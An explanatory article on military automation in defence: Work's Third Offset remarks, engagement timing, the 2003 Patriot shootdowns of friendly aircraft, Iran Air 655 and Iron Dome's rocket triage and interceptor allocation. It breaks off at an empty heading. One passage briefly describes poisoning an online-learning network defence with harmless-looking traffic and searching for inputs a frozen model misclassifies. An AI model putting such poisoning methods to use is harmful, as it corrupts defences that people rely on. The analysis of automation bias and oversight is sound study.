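# Military AI for Automated Defence and Self-Designing Tools

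## What automated responses and self-designing tools are

An automated response is a defensive action that a machine selects, and may also carry out, after it detects an attack. For example, a ship's gun may fire on an incoming missile without waiting for an order, or software may cut an intruder off from a computer network. A self-designing tool is one whose design or settings come wholly or partly from an algorithm, with varying degrees of human direction. Examples include a jammer that composes its own radio signals and a program that repairs flaws in other software. Armed forces want automated responses because some attacks are over in seconds. They want self-designing tools because an opponent can change a radar signal or malicious code faster than engineers can rework the defence against it. Much of the effort goes into learning systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from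 training on data or from trial and error, and not only from rules that people wrote.

### The Third Offset Strategy

Robert Work, then the American Deputy Secretary of Defense, set out the idea in speeches in 2015 and 2016. He was arguing for the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had launched in November 2014, as Hasik recounts in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018). In Pentagon language, an offset is a way to make up for an opponent's strength without matching it tank for tank. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to balance larger Soviet armies, and in the 1970s it turned to precision-guided weapons. Work believed Russia and China had since caught up in guided weapons, and he looked to artificial intelligence and autonomy for the next advantage.

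In a November 2015 speech, US Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said a "learning machine" would be needed against cyberattacks, electronic attacks, attacks on satellites and the systems around them, and missiles "screaming in at you at Mach 6", according to Pellerin (2015), who covered the speech for the Pentagon's news service. A month later, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he said that only people should decide to use lethal force, but that forces under attack "at machine speeds" need a machine to protect them. Pellerin (2016), in *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*, quotes him in March 2016 as willing to delegate such authority only for "things that go faster than human reaction time".

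Two of Work's examples were systems that not only react quickly but also change their own defences or signals during use. At a Navy forum in December 2016, he described a cyber system that recognises an attack, identifies weaknesses and corrects its own defences. He also described a "cognitive" electronic warfare system that creates new waveforms (the shape and timing of radio signals) while it operates. Electronic warfare is the use of radio signals to detect, deceive or jam an opponent's radars and communications, and the defence against such use. The news report *Work: Third Offset Focus is to Improve U.S. Battle Networks* (2016) presents both examples as illustrations of the strategy and gives no test results.

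The strategy's aims have outlasted its name. RAND's *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* credits it with shaping the National Defense Strategy of 2018. Hasik doubted that autonomy and AI would give the United States a lasting lead, and Work himself had conceded that most of the technology came from commercial firms and that any rival could buy it. At a defence forum in 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth called for faster work on AI, autonomy and the protection of American territory, which includes the planned Golden Dome missile shield, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*.

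Russian and Chinese plans are less clear. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, wrote in February 2013 that robots would fill future battlefields and that a "fully robotized unit" able to conduct operations independently might appear in the near future. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) quotes the passage from an English version that the Russia scholar Mark Galeotti published. Gerasimov described a possibility and gave no programme or date. A later book chapter, Work's *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, says that the People's Liberation Army regards AI as a possible means of surpassing the American military in operational effectiveness. Work is an American advocate describing a rival, and his account does not establish how much the Chinese military would let a machine do alone. He also suspected that authoritarian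 governments would move towards full automation because they distrust their own soldiers, citing a Soviet design for a fully automatic network of sensors and long-range weapons. One design is weak evidence for a general claim about authoritarian governments, especially since the American navy also has an automatic mode.

### The steps of an engagement and the time they take

An engagement is one attempt to stop one target. Strictly, it runs from the decision to act to the check on the result, but including the earlier work by sensors and computers that informs the decision gives six steps. First, a sensor detects something that stands out from the background. Fire control (the sensing, computing and orders that direct a weapon at a target) then combines repeated measurements into a track, which gives the object's speed and likely path. Next, the defender identifies the object, which could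 be a hostile missile, a friendly aircraft, a decoy or a bird. The defender then assigns a weapon to the target, a hard calculation known as weapon-target assignment when there are many targets and few interceptors. The fifth step is to act, by firing or jamming. Finally, a person or machine assesses whether the action worked, because a miss may call for another shot. Defence of a computer network follows much the same order, with suspicious traffic in place of a radar echo and a blocked connection in place of a shot.

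Work's Mach 6 missile shows how little time these steps may have. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second near sea level, so Mach 6 is roughly 2 km a second. If a radar first picks the missile up 40 km away,

40 km ÷ 2 km per second = 20 seconds

remain for everything, including the interceptor's flight. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the interceptor averages 1 km a second and must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The missile crosses that line 17.5 seconds after detection. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach it, so it has to leave the launcher within 12.5 seconds. If the radar takes 4 seconds to form a reliable track and the computer takes 2 more to identify the object and assign a weapon, a person has 6.5 seconds to read the display, understand it and approve the shot. After a miss at the 5 km line, 2.5 seconds are left.

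The time available depends a good deal on the assumed figures. A radar that found the same missile at 400 km would give the defender 200 seconds, and a person could reasonably approve each shot. Large numbers of missiles reduce the time for each decision. In the transcript *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (Brookings Institution, 2016), Work speaks of 60 missiles arriving at Mach 2 or 3. At Mach 3 a missile takes about 40 seconds to cover 40 km. An operator handling 60 of them one at a time would have two-thirds of a second for each, and less after subtracting the interceptors' flight time. A cyberattack may leave no time to respond before it arrives, since the hostile code can already be inside the network when the defender first notices it.

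### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Navies faced the problem of speed long before learning systems were of much use to them. Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is an American warship's last defence against missiles. It entered production in 1978 and was first installed on a ship, the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The gun automatically searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. At 4,500 rounds a minute, it would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. According to FAS's reference page on Phalanx, the gun can do all this without help from the ship's other systems, and the crew have a manual override.

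People decided in advance what such a gun treats as a threat. A simple rule might cover any object that approaches above a certain speed on a path that would bring it close to the ship. The rule can be wrong, but an engineer can read it and work out how it will classify a given radar track. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, places Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper gun among the early weapons that apply force based on sensor input, and observes that they have raised comparatively few legal and ethical concerns. One reason is presumably that very few other objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile.

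The task became less clear-cut when navies began to use the gun against other targets. The Block 1B version, which first went to sea in 1999, can also engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Speed and direction are not enough to tell whether a speedboat is carrying attackers or a fishing party. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's account, says that this version adds control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the gun engages it.

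Speed alone is a reason to automate, but fixed rules can provide that automation. Learning is meant for cases that are hard to put into a rule or that nobody foresaw. For example, a small drone and a large bird can give similar radar echoes, and a new jamming signal will not match anything in a stored library. A system trained on many recorded examples may pick up regularities that its makers never specified. But its makers then have no short rule to inspect, and a system that does well on the training examples may still fail on an object unlike any of them.

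Work tended not to distinguish between the two. In April 2016, in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, he defended automatic missile defence by arguing that the machine "will do exactly what it is programmed to do". That fairly describes a gun that follows written rules, but it is much less reassuring about a system whose behaviour came from training. In his later chapter, Work accepted that AI systems would make mistakes in combat, as people do, and asked only that their decisions be faster and no worse than human ones. To apply that standard, someone has to measure human and machine error rates under realistic conditions, because rates measured on a quiet test range may not hold in a crowded sky.

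### The operator's place

The operator is the person who runs or supervises a system while it is in use. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so a weapon keeps firing if that person does nothing.

Phalanx in automatic mode has a human on the loop, and Work described much the same arrangement for Aegis, the American navy's system for tracking and engaging air attacks. He told the Brookings audience that Aegis has had an automatic option since 1986 and that a crew facing 60 missiles will "hit the I believe button". In Brussels he said that the human makes the decision "but the machine protects". He meant a decision covering a whole raid, after which the computer selects the individual targets. People can therefore exercise judgment only in choosing when to switch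 the mode on and what limits to set beforehand.

Others hope to keep a person in the loop by making the decision quicker. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises a 2025 paper by Captain Hudson Pearce, an American officer, on defence against small drones. He proposes that AI combine the sensor data and offer the operator a few clear options, such as jamming, misdirecting or destroying the drone. This would save the time people spend piecing the data together, but the operator would see only the software's picture and have little chance to check it within a few seconds. Sadler, a navy captain who favoured the Third Offset, wrote that engaging targets at increasing speed "diminishes direct human control". American forces must also follow a Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons.

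### Frozen models and online learning

A learning system does not have to keep learning once it is in service. A frozen model does not change after deployment, so the version in use is the one its makers tested. If an opponent tries something new, the model stays the same until its makers train and release a replacement. A system with online learning continues to learn in use and may adapt to a new attack within the same mission. Its behaviour therefore changes after it has been tested, which is why Sadler called for continuous testing of learning machines as their programming evolves.

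Online learning also exposes a system to tampering. Work told the Brookings audience that an outsider can get into a learning machine and make it learn things its owners do not want it to learn. An attacker might, for instance, send harmless-looking traffic into a network for weeks until the defence treats it as normal. Freezing the model prevents this kind of attack, but an attacker can still corrupt the training data beforehand or search for inputs that the finished model gets wrong.

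A frozen model can still produce something new. For example, a jammer may carry a fixed program that measures an unfamiliar radar signal and computes a waveform to suit it. No engineer may ever have seen that waveform, even though the model has not changed. Learning in use and designing in use are therefore separate abilities, and "adaptive", a common word in this field, can refer to either.

### Three degrees of self-design

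In the mildest form, an algorithm makes a proposal and a person accepts, alters or rejects it. Work liked to illustrate this with freestyle chess, in which a human player uses a computer during the game. Defense News reported that he said in London in 2015 that the computer "runs through possibilities and presents them to the human", and that he claimed such pairs routinely beat people alone and machines alone. Chess players have minutes to consider a suggestion, so the game is a better model for an engineer at a desk than for an operator with 6.5 seconds. An engineer can also build the proposed part, test it and throw it away.

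A second possibility is to regenerate the tool between missions. In December 2015, Work gave the example of a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One missile flies high and tracks how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something that is missing from its library, it reports back over a network, a learning machine suggests a response, and the mission commander has the software changed in the next seven missiles. A person still decides whether to make the change, and there may be time for a quick test. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon about whether anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

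The furthest degree is a tool that changes itself in use. Work contrasted it with older practice in electronic warfare. When the crew of a jamming aircraft met an unknown waveform, they could not counter it. They flew home, specialists reproduced and studied the signal, and a countermeasure followed some time later. He expected ARC and BLADE, two programmes at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to deal with the new waveform during the mission. The network that corrects its own defences also belongs here if it installs the correction without waiting for approval.

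Work's public assurances do not fit this last degree well. In May 2016, according to Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, he told an audience that the Pentagon was not trying to create machines that write their own code or lock people out. Seven months later he was describing defences that correct themselves. The two statements are compatible if a self-correcting system only picks among settings that people have already approved, but much less so if it writes its own repairs. Testers can try each approved setting, but they cannot try every waveform or repair that an algorithm might someday produce. They can, however, set limits in advance, such as radio frequencies that the system must not jam because friendly forces use them, and then try hard to make the system break those limits before an opponent does.

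## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Patriot is the US Army's mobile defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station and launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The control station's computer classified radar tracks using rules engineers had written. It did not learn before or during the war, so the shootdowns are evidence about automation in general and the people who supervise it.

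Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls one of the contractor's engineers telling him that the firm had adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk of error. Patriot operates in lower, much busier airspace. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, and his early work supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use that mode.

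The Army changed its mind about the Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no losses, and according to Hawley, the Army left the war with far too much confidence in the automatic mode.

### The Tornado, 22 March

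The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before three in the morning local time. Its pilot had just begun his descent from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and it seemed to be heading straight for them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired without approval from any headquarters, because the rules of engagement already allowed a battery to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

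The main safeguard against such a mistake was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal queries an aircraft and a transponder on board replies. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado's probably was not. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started and the navigator had checked his switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

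Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Because the missing reply had contributed to the classification, it could not also serve as an independent check on it. The flight criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on what Iraq was known to have.

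The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that delays firing at a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar.

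American and British investigators stressed different causes. US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The British account is more useful for prevention because transponders will sometimes fail, and a defence that treats an aircraft that sends no signal as a missile will then repeat the mistake.

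### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target without launching a missile. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley says there was no such missile, and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who was running the engagement, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. In that mode the system needed only a ready launcher, and the first one available fired a missile.

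The interceptor was a PAC-3, a version of the Patriot missile that uses its own seeker on the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker found no ballistic missile and instead found the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Nobody had ordered an attack on his aircraft, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged it. He does not say how many seconds were available, but notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a battery to seek permission from the Air Force.

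Accounts of the cause differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's finding that two batteries had misidentified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but Central Command's public summary gave no further detail. Hawley described a misclassified aircraft in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), then gave the fuller account of a false track in 2017. Better aircraft recognition would have helped if the radar track was White's jet, but not if it was interference, which has no transponder to answer an IFF query. Both kinds of error seem to have occurred in Iraq. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS reporter who had been in Patriot command posts, where some reported missiles did not exist and others were American aircraft. Once, a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer,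 ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. The standby arrangement looks like a poor safeguard, because it made the decision to fire depend on an order about the state of the launchers, which an officer could give without intending to shoot at anything.

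### How often an alarm is real

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Take a hypothetical case in which 1 radar track in 1,000 is hostile. The classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 tracks,

100 hostile tracks × 99% = 99 real alarms

99,900 harmless tracks × 1% = 999 false alarms

99 ÷ (99 + 999) = about 9%

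so ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" could easily assume the reverse. To make even half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%. In a mass attack where half the tracks were hostile, on the other hand, the original classifier would be right in 99% of its alarms without any change.

Iraq in 2003 was much closer to the rare-target case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition sorties, and put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. It judged that crews had learned to trust largely automatic software that was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to that war. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate far below the 1% in the example, but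 those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units. Counting sorties gives only a rough comparison, because many flights never came near a battery while others passed several. The board estimated that Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, enough for a very small chance of failure to produce an accident.

The batteries also succeeded in eight of their nine engagements against missiles, and probably in the ninth. None of those missiles killed anyone. A stricter firing rule might have spared the aircraft but also let a missile through. The board called for more operator control but did not suggest abandoning automation.

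### From operator to monitor

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that they reported two main problems. Designers had automated every function they could and left the rest to people, which the team called undisciplined automation. Crews also relied on the machine more than its performance justified, an example of automation bias.

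Hawley explains how the first problem leads to the second. An operator who controls a system directly stays familiar with the information by handling it. Automation takes over that work and leaves the operator to watch for faults, often on more indicators than before. Attention drifts during the hours when nothing happens. Each uneventful shift strengthens the operator's belief that the computer is right, so checks seem less necessary, and the skills needed to take over decline from lack of use. When an odd track appears, the operator has about a minute to work out the whole situation again and judge the computer's answer. Patriot made this harder because its automatic mode had few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without stopping it.

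American air defence units were supposed to keep "positive human control". Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. He argues that if the crew cannot tell when the computer is wrong, the system is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

His account deserves weight partly because he had made the argument before the accidents, in a 1992 paper on the dangers of automated air defence. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But two shootdowns are a small sample, and boredom does not obviously explain the Tornado shootdown. The British board called that crew fully trained, and they followed the rules, but their training lacked practice at spotting false alarms and the threats specific to Iraq.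 An alert crew with the same training might well have fired too.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors fix the requirements first, and operators try the result near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalls in the study an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The study also covers the opposite failure, in the 1991 war, when a battery did not stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran because a timing error had grown while its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the flaw and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

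Hawley's main advice on training was to develop expertise rather than speed at drills. He wanted crews to work through difficult cases with expert instructors, learn how the software reaches its classifications, and find out by experience when to trust it. Simulators help, but instructors have trouble reproducing the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene. According to research he cites, basic competence in this kind of work takes several years, and the Army kept moving people to other posts before they reached it. His team tried the approach with soldiers from a Patriot unit and reported good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method.

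This advice is in some tension with Hawley's other remarks. He says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and that reliable supervision may be too much to ask. He still accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where an operator who distrusts the machine and keeps interfering could be just as dangerous.

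### Iran Air 655

People can also make the fatal mistake when the machine's data are largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew of the Aegis-equipped ship mistook the climbing airliner for an F-14 fighter diving to attack them.

The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain William Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation,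 estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles of the ship.

The misidentification began when an operator using the identification friend or foe (IFF) system picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The operator had set his equipment to query the area around the airport, and that setting did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so the military reply may well have come from a different aircraft on the ground. He reported that the aircraft was an F-14, and most of the team accepted this.

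A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The investigators consulted medical experts, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack disregards information that does not fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have read the altitude on his console, but he relied on his colleagues' reports and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

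The software may have made the confusion worse. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, describes how Rogers asked about the airliner using a track number that the computer had since given to an American jet. He received accurate information about the jet, which was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded in 1988 that Aegis performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Both findings could be true even if the design made it easy to ask about the wrong aircraft.

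The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the flight. Her captain, David Carlson, had heard the F-14 report too, but he saw the aircraft climbing steadily and detected no fighter radar signals. He pointed his missile radar at it, which a military pilot would probably have noticed, and got no reaction. He concluded that it was an airliner but, Cox writes, kept this to himself because he assumed that the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave her crew better information.

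Reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, given the other uncertainties and how little time was left. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because the aircraft would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile". The task force's guidance told ships to label all tracks originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". If Crowe was right, a clearer display might not have saved the airliner, and the broad label did much the same harm as Patriot's broad missile criteria. Recent experience also encouraged crews to assume that contacts were hostile. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and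 two were commercial flights. But those figures covered only the aircraft that ships had chosen to challenge, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July.

### Army and Navy practice

The Army and the Navy limited automatic fire in different ways. On Vincennes, the captain's standing orders allowed only him and the tactical action officer to release weapons. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on. In the Patriot batteries of April 2003, the computer was kept from firing only by having the launchers on standby, and a routine order took them off standby.

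Both services had prepared their crews better for an attack than for harmless traffic. Vincennes had the Navy's highest readiness ratings, although she missed two of the usual exercises because she left early for the Gulf. Off the Philippines in May 1988, her crew practised against 17 attacking aircraft with ordinary air traffic nearby. According to the US Department of Defense, they told friend from enemy mainly by encrypted military IFF signals, which airliners cannot send. The officer responsible for checking the air reports was also inexperienced. The Patriot crews had drilled on generic threats, which likewise left them less prepared for harmless traffic.

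The remedies addressed different failures. For the Navy, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior member of the team confirm important reports before they reached the captain. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how people perform under stress. These recommendations do not establish how Aegis crews later trained.

The Army's main technical change was to add a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their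 authority to fire even in self-defence. No battery fired again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested when it would have been most dangerous.

### What carries over to learning systems

Patriot and Aegis followed rules that people had written, but the same base-rate calculation applies to a learned classifier, and people would have the same difficulty watching a reliable one for rare mistakes. *Machine Failing* argues that military AI will still be software, with the same risks from poor interfaces and late advice from operators. The Army used Patriot's nuclear-war mode and worldwide missile criteria in the crowded sky over Kuwait and Iraq. A learning system can be similarly mismatched to its use if its training examples come from one region or war and its users take it to another.

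Such a fault would be harder to find and repair in a learned classifier. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. The classifier may have no such list, so its makers would have to add examples of descending aircraft with dead transponders, retrain it, and then check that it still recognised real missiles. They would also have to think of that combination, ideally before it caused an accident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a certification process before the Pentagon awards a contract, partly to find out when a weapon is most likely to fail.

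Online learning would also make it harder to follow Hawley's advice that crews learn when to distrust the machine. Operators can learn from experience what mistakes a frozen model makes, but a system that keeps learning may stop making those mistakes and start making others.

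## Rocket and drone defence: choosing what to shoot at

Patriot's crews had to work out whether an object was hostile. The crews of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, usually have less doubt, because few other objects rise from a launch site in Gaza and follow a rocket's path. Their problem is the number of targets. In five weeks of 2006, Hezbollah fired almost 4,000 rockets into northern Israel, more than any affordable stock of interceptors could have stopped.

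Iron Dome saves interceptors by not firing at rockets that will land where nobody lives. Its radar tracks the first part of a rocket's flight, its computer calculates where the rocket will land, and the system engages the rocket only if that point is in a built-up area. *Lessons from the Iron Dome* (Shapir, 2013) counts this among the system's important advantages. The method suits simple rockets because they cannot steer. Once the motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine the rest of the path. A drone can turn, so a prediction of where it will land soon goes out of date.

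The idea of firing only at dangerous rockets came from a shortage of money. Moment's *Inside the Iron Dome* (2018) tells the story through Chanoch Levin, who led Iron Dome's development at Rafael, Israel's state-owned arms company. Israel's defence minister wanted a working system within 30 months and a cost below $100,000 per interception. The army had observed that only about a quarter of the rockets from Gaza landed where they could hurt people, so Levin's team decided not to fire at the rest. An early battery had three launchers with 20 interceptors each. At one interceptor per rocket, it would run out after 60 rockets if it fired at all of them, but would last for about 240 if it fired only at the dangerous quarter.

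The computer sorts rockets by the harm they are likely to do, but this depends on human judgments about what to protect. Someone has to mark the defended areas on a map and set a margin around them within which a predicted impact will make the system fire. Suppose the computer expects a rocket to land 200 metres outside a town, but the estimate could be wrong by 300 metres. With a wide enough margin, the system fires at the rocket, whereas a narrower margin saves an interceptor but risks a hit on the town.

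Triage also makes success rates hard to interpret. In March 2012, Iron Dome classed 71 rockets as heading for populated areas and tried to stop them, with a claimed success rate of 80%, or about 57 rockets. In May 2026 Yuval Steinitz, chairman of the system's manufacturer, Rafael, spoke of 40,000 rockets and missiles from Lebanon and Gaza and said that Iron Dome had intercepted "the overwhelming majority" at a rate close to 99%, according to JNS's *Steinitz* (2026). If about three-quarters of them were heading for open ground, Iron Dome would have ignored most of them, so the manufacturer's percentage presumably covers only the rockets it engaged. Such a rate leaves out any rocket that the system wrongly classed as harmless.

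### What Iron Dome's operators decide

A rocket from Gaza can leave less than 15 seconds to decide whether to launch an interceptor. According to Moment, the automated system makes that decision alone. Five soldiers monitor it from a trailer near the launchers but have no time to press a fire button. During the first successful test, in 2009, the test director had counted down to three when the interceptor took off by itself and destroyed the target.

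Other accounts give the soldiers a larger part. Israel Today says they decide "in a split second" whether to fire, and The Jerusalem Post describes a system that launches an interceptor or recommends a launch. The accounts may describe different modes or periods. Levin led the design, so his version is better evidence of what the engineers intended, though crews may since have adopted other procedures. The disagreement matters less than it first appears, because a soldier with a split second to accept a recommendation cannot recalculate the rocket's path and could refuse only for a reason that was already clear, such as a known fault in the radar.

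People have more influence between attacks. In Ynet's *Vigilant to threat from Iran*, an Iron Dome battery commander, Major N., described a month of simulator training and live-fire drills in early 2026, with a debriefing after every success and failure. She said the current versions of Iron Dome differed from those of June 2025, when Israel had last fought Iran. Her mention of versions fits better with engineers revising the software between rounds of fighting than with online learning. Moment's reference to "constantly recalibrating" algorithms that used data from each interception could suggest the latter.

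### Weapon-target assignment

Ignoring harmless rockets settles which ones deserve an interceptor. The defender must then solve the weapon-target assignment problem, dividing a limited stock of interceptors among the dangerous rockets. Its standard form is

minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

with each interceptor used at most once.

The incoming threats are numbered j and the interceptors i. V_j is the value of what threat j would destroy if it got through. The probability that interceptor i stops threat j is p_ij, so the probability that it fails is 1 − p_ij. The defender chooses x_ij, which is 1 if interceptor i is sent at threat j and 0 if not. Π_i multiplies the factors for all interceptors to give the probability that threat j survives everything sent at it. An interceptor not sent at threat j contributes a factor of 1. Multiplying each threat's survival probability by V_j and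 adding up the results for all threats (Σ_j) gives the expected loss, which is the average damage if the same attack took place many times. The constraint Σ_j x_ij ≤ 1 for every i means that each interceptor can be sent at no more than one threat.

Suppose a defender faces two threats, worth 10 and 4, and has three interceptors that each succeed with probability 0.7. A threat has a 0.3 chance of getting past one interceptor, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 past two, and 0.027 past three. Holding an interceptor back gains nothing in this version, so the defender has four ways to divide the three interceptors between the threats.

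| Sent at the first threat | Sent at the second threat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.09 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 4 × 0.027 = 10.11 |

The best allocation is two interceptors at the first threat and one at the second. Sending the third interceptor at the more valuable first threat would reduce the expected loss by only 0.63, compared with 2.8 if it is sent at the second, which would otherwise have none. The formula also covers Iron Dome's triage. A rocket heading for an empty field has V_j = 0, so intercepting it cannot reduce the loss.

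Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if interceptors fail independently. If both miss because the radar has the target in the wrong place, firing the second gives no extra protection. In the worst case, where they always succeed or fail together, the best choice in the table leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, twice the figure calculated for independent failures.

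Having time to check the results between shots has the opposite effect. Suppose the defender fires one interceptor at each threat, checks the results, and then fires the third at the more valuable threat still flying. The expected loss drops from 2.1 to about 1.5, and 49% of the time both first shots succeed and the third interceptor isn't needed. This method, known as shoot-look-shoot, requires early detection. The defender in the earlier Mach 6 example had only 2.5 seconds left after a miss.

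### When interceptors run short

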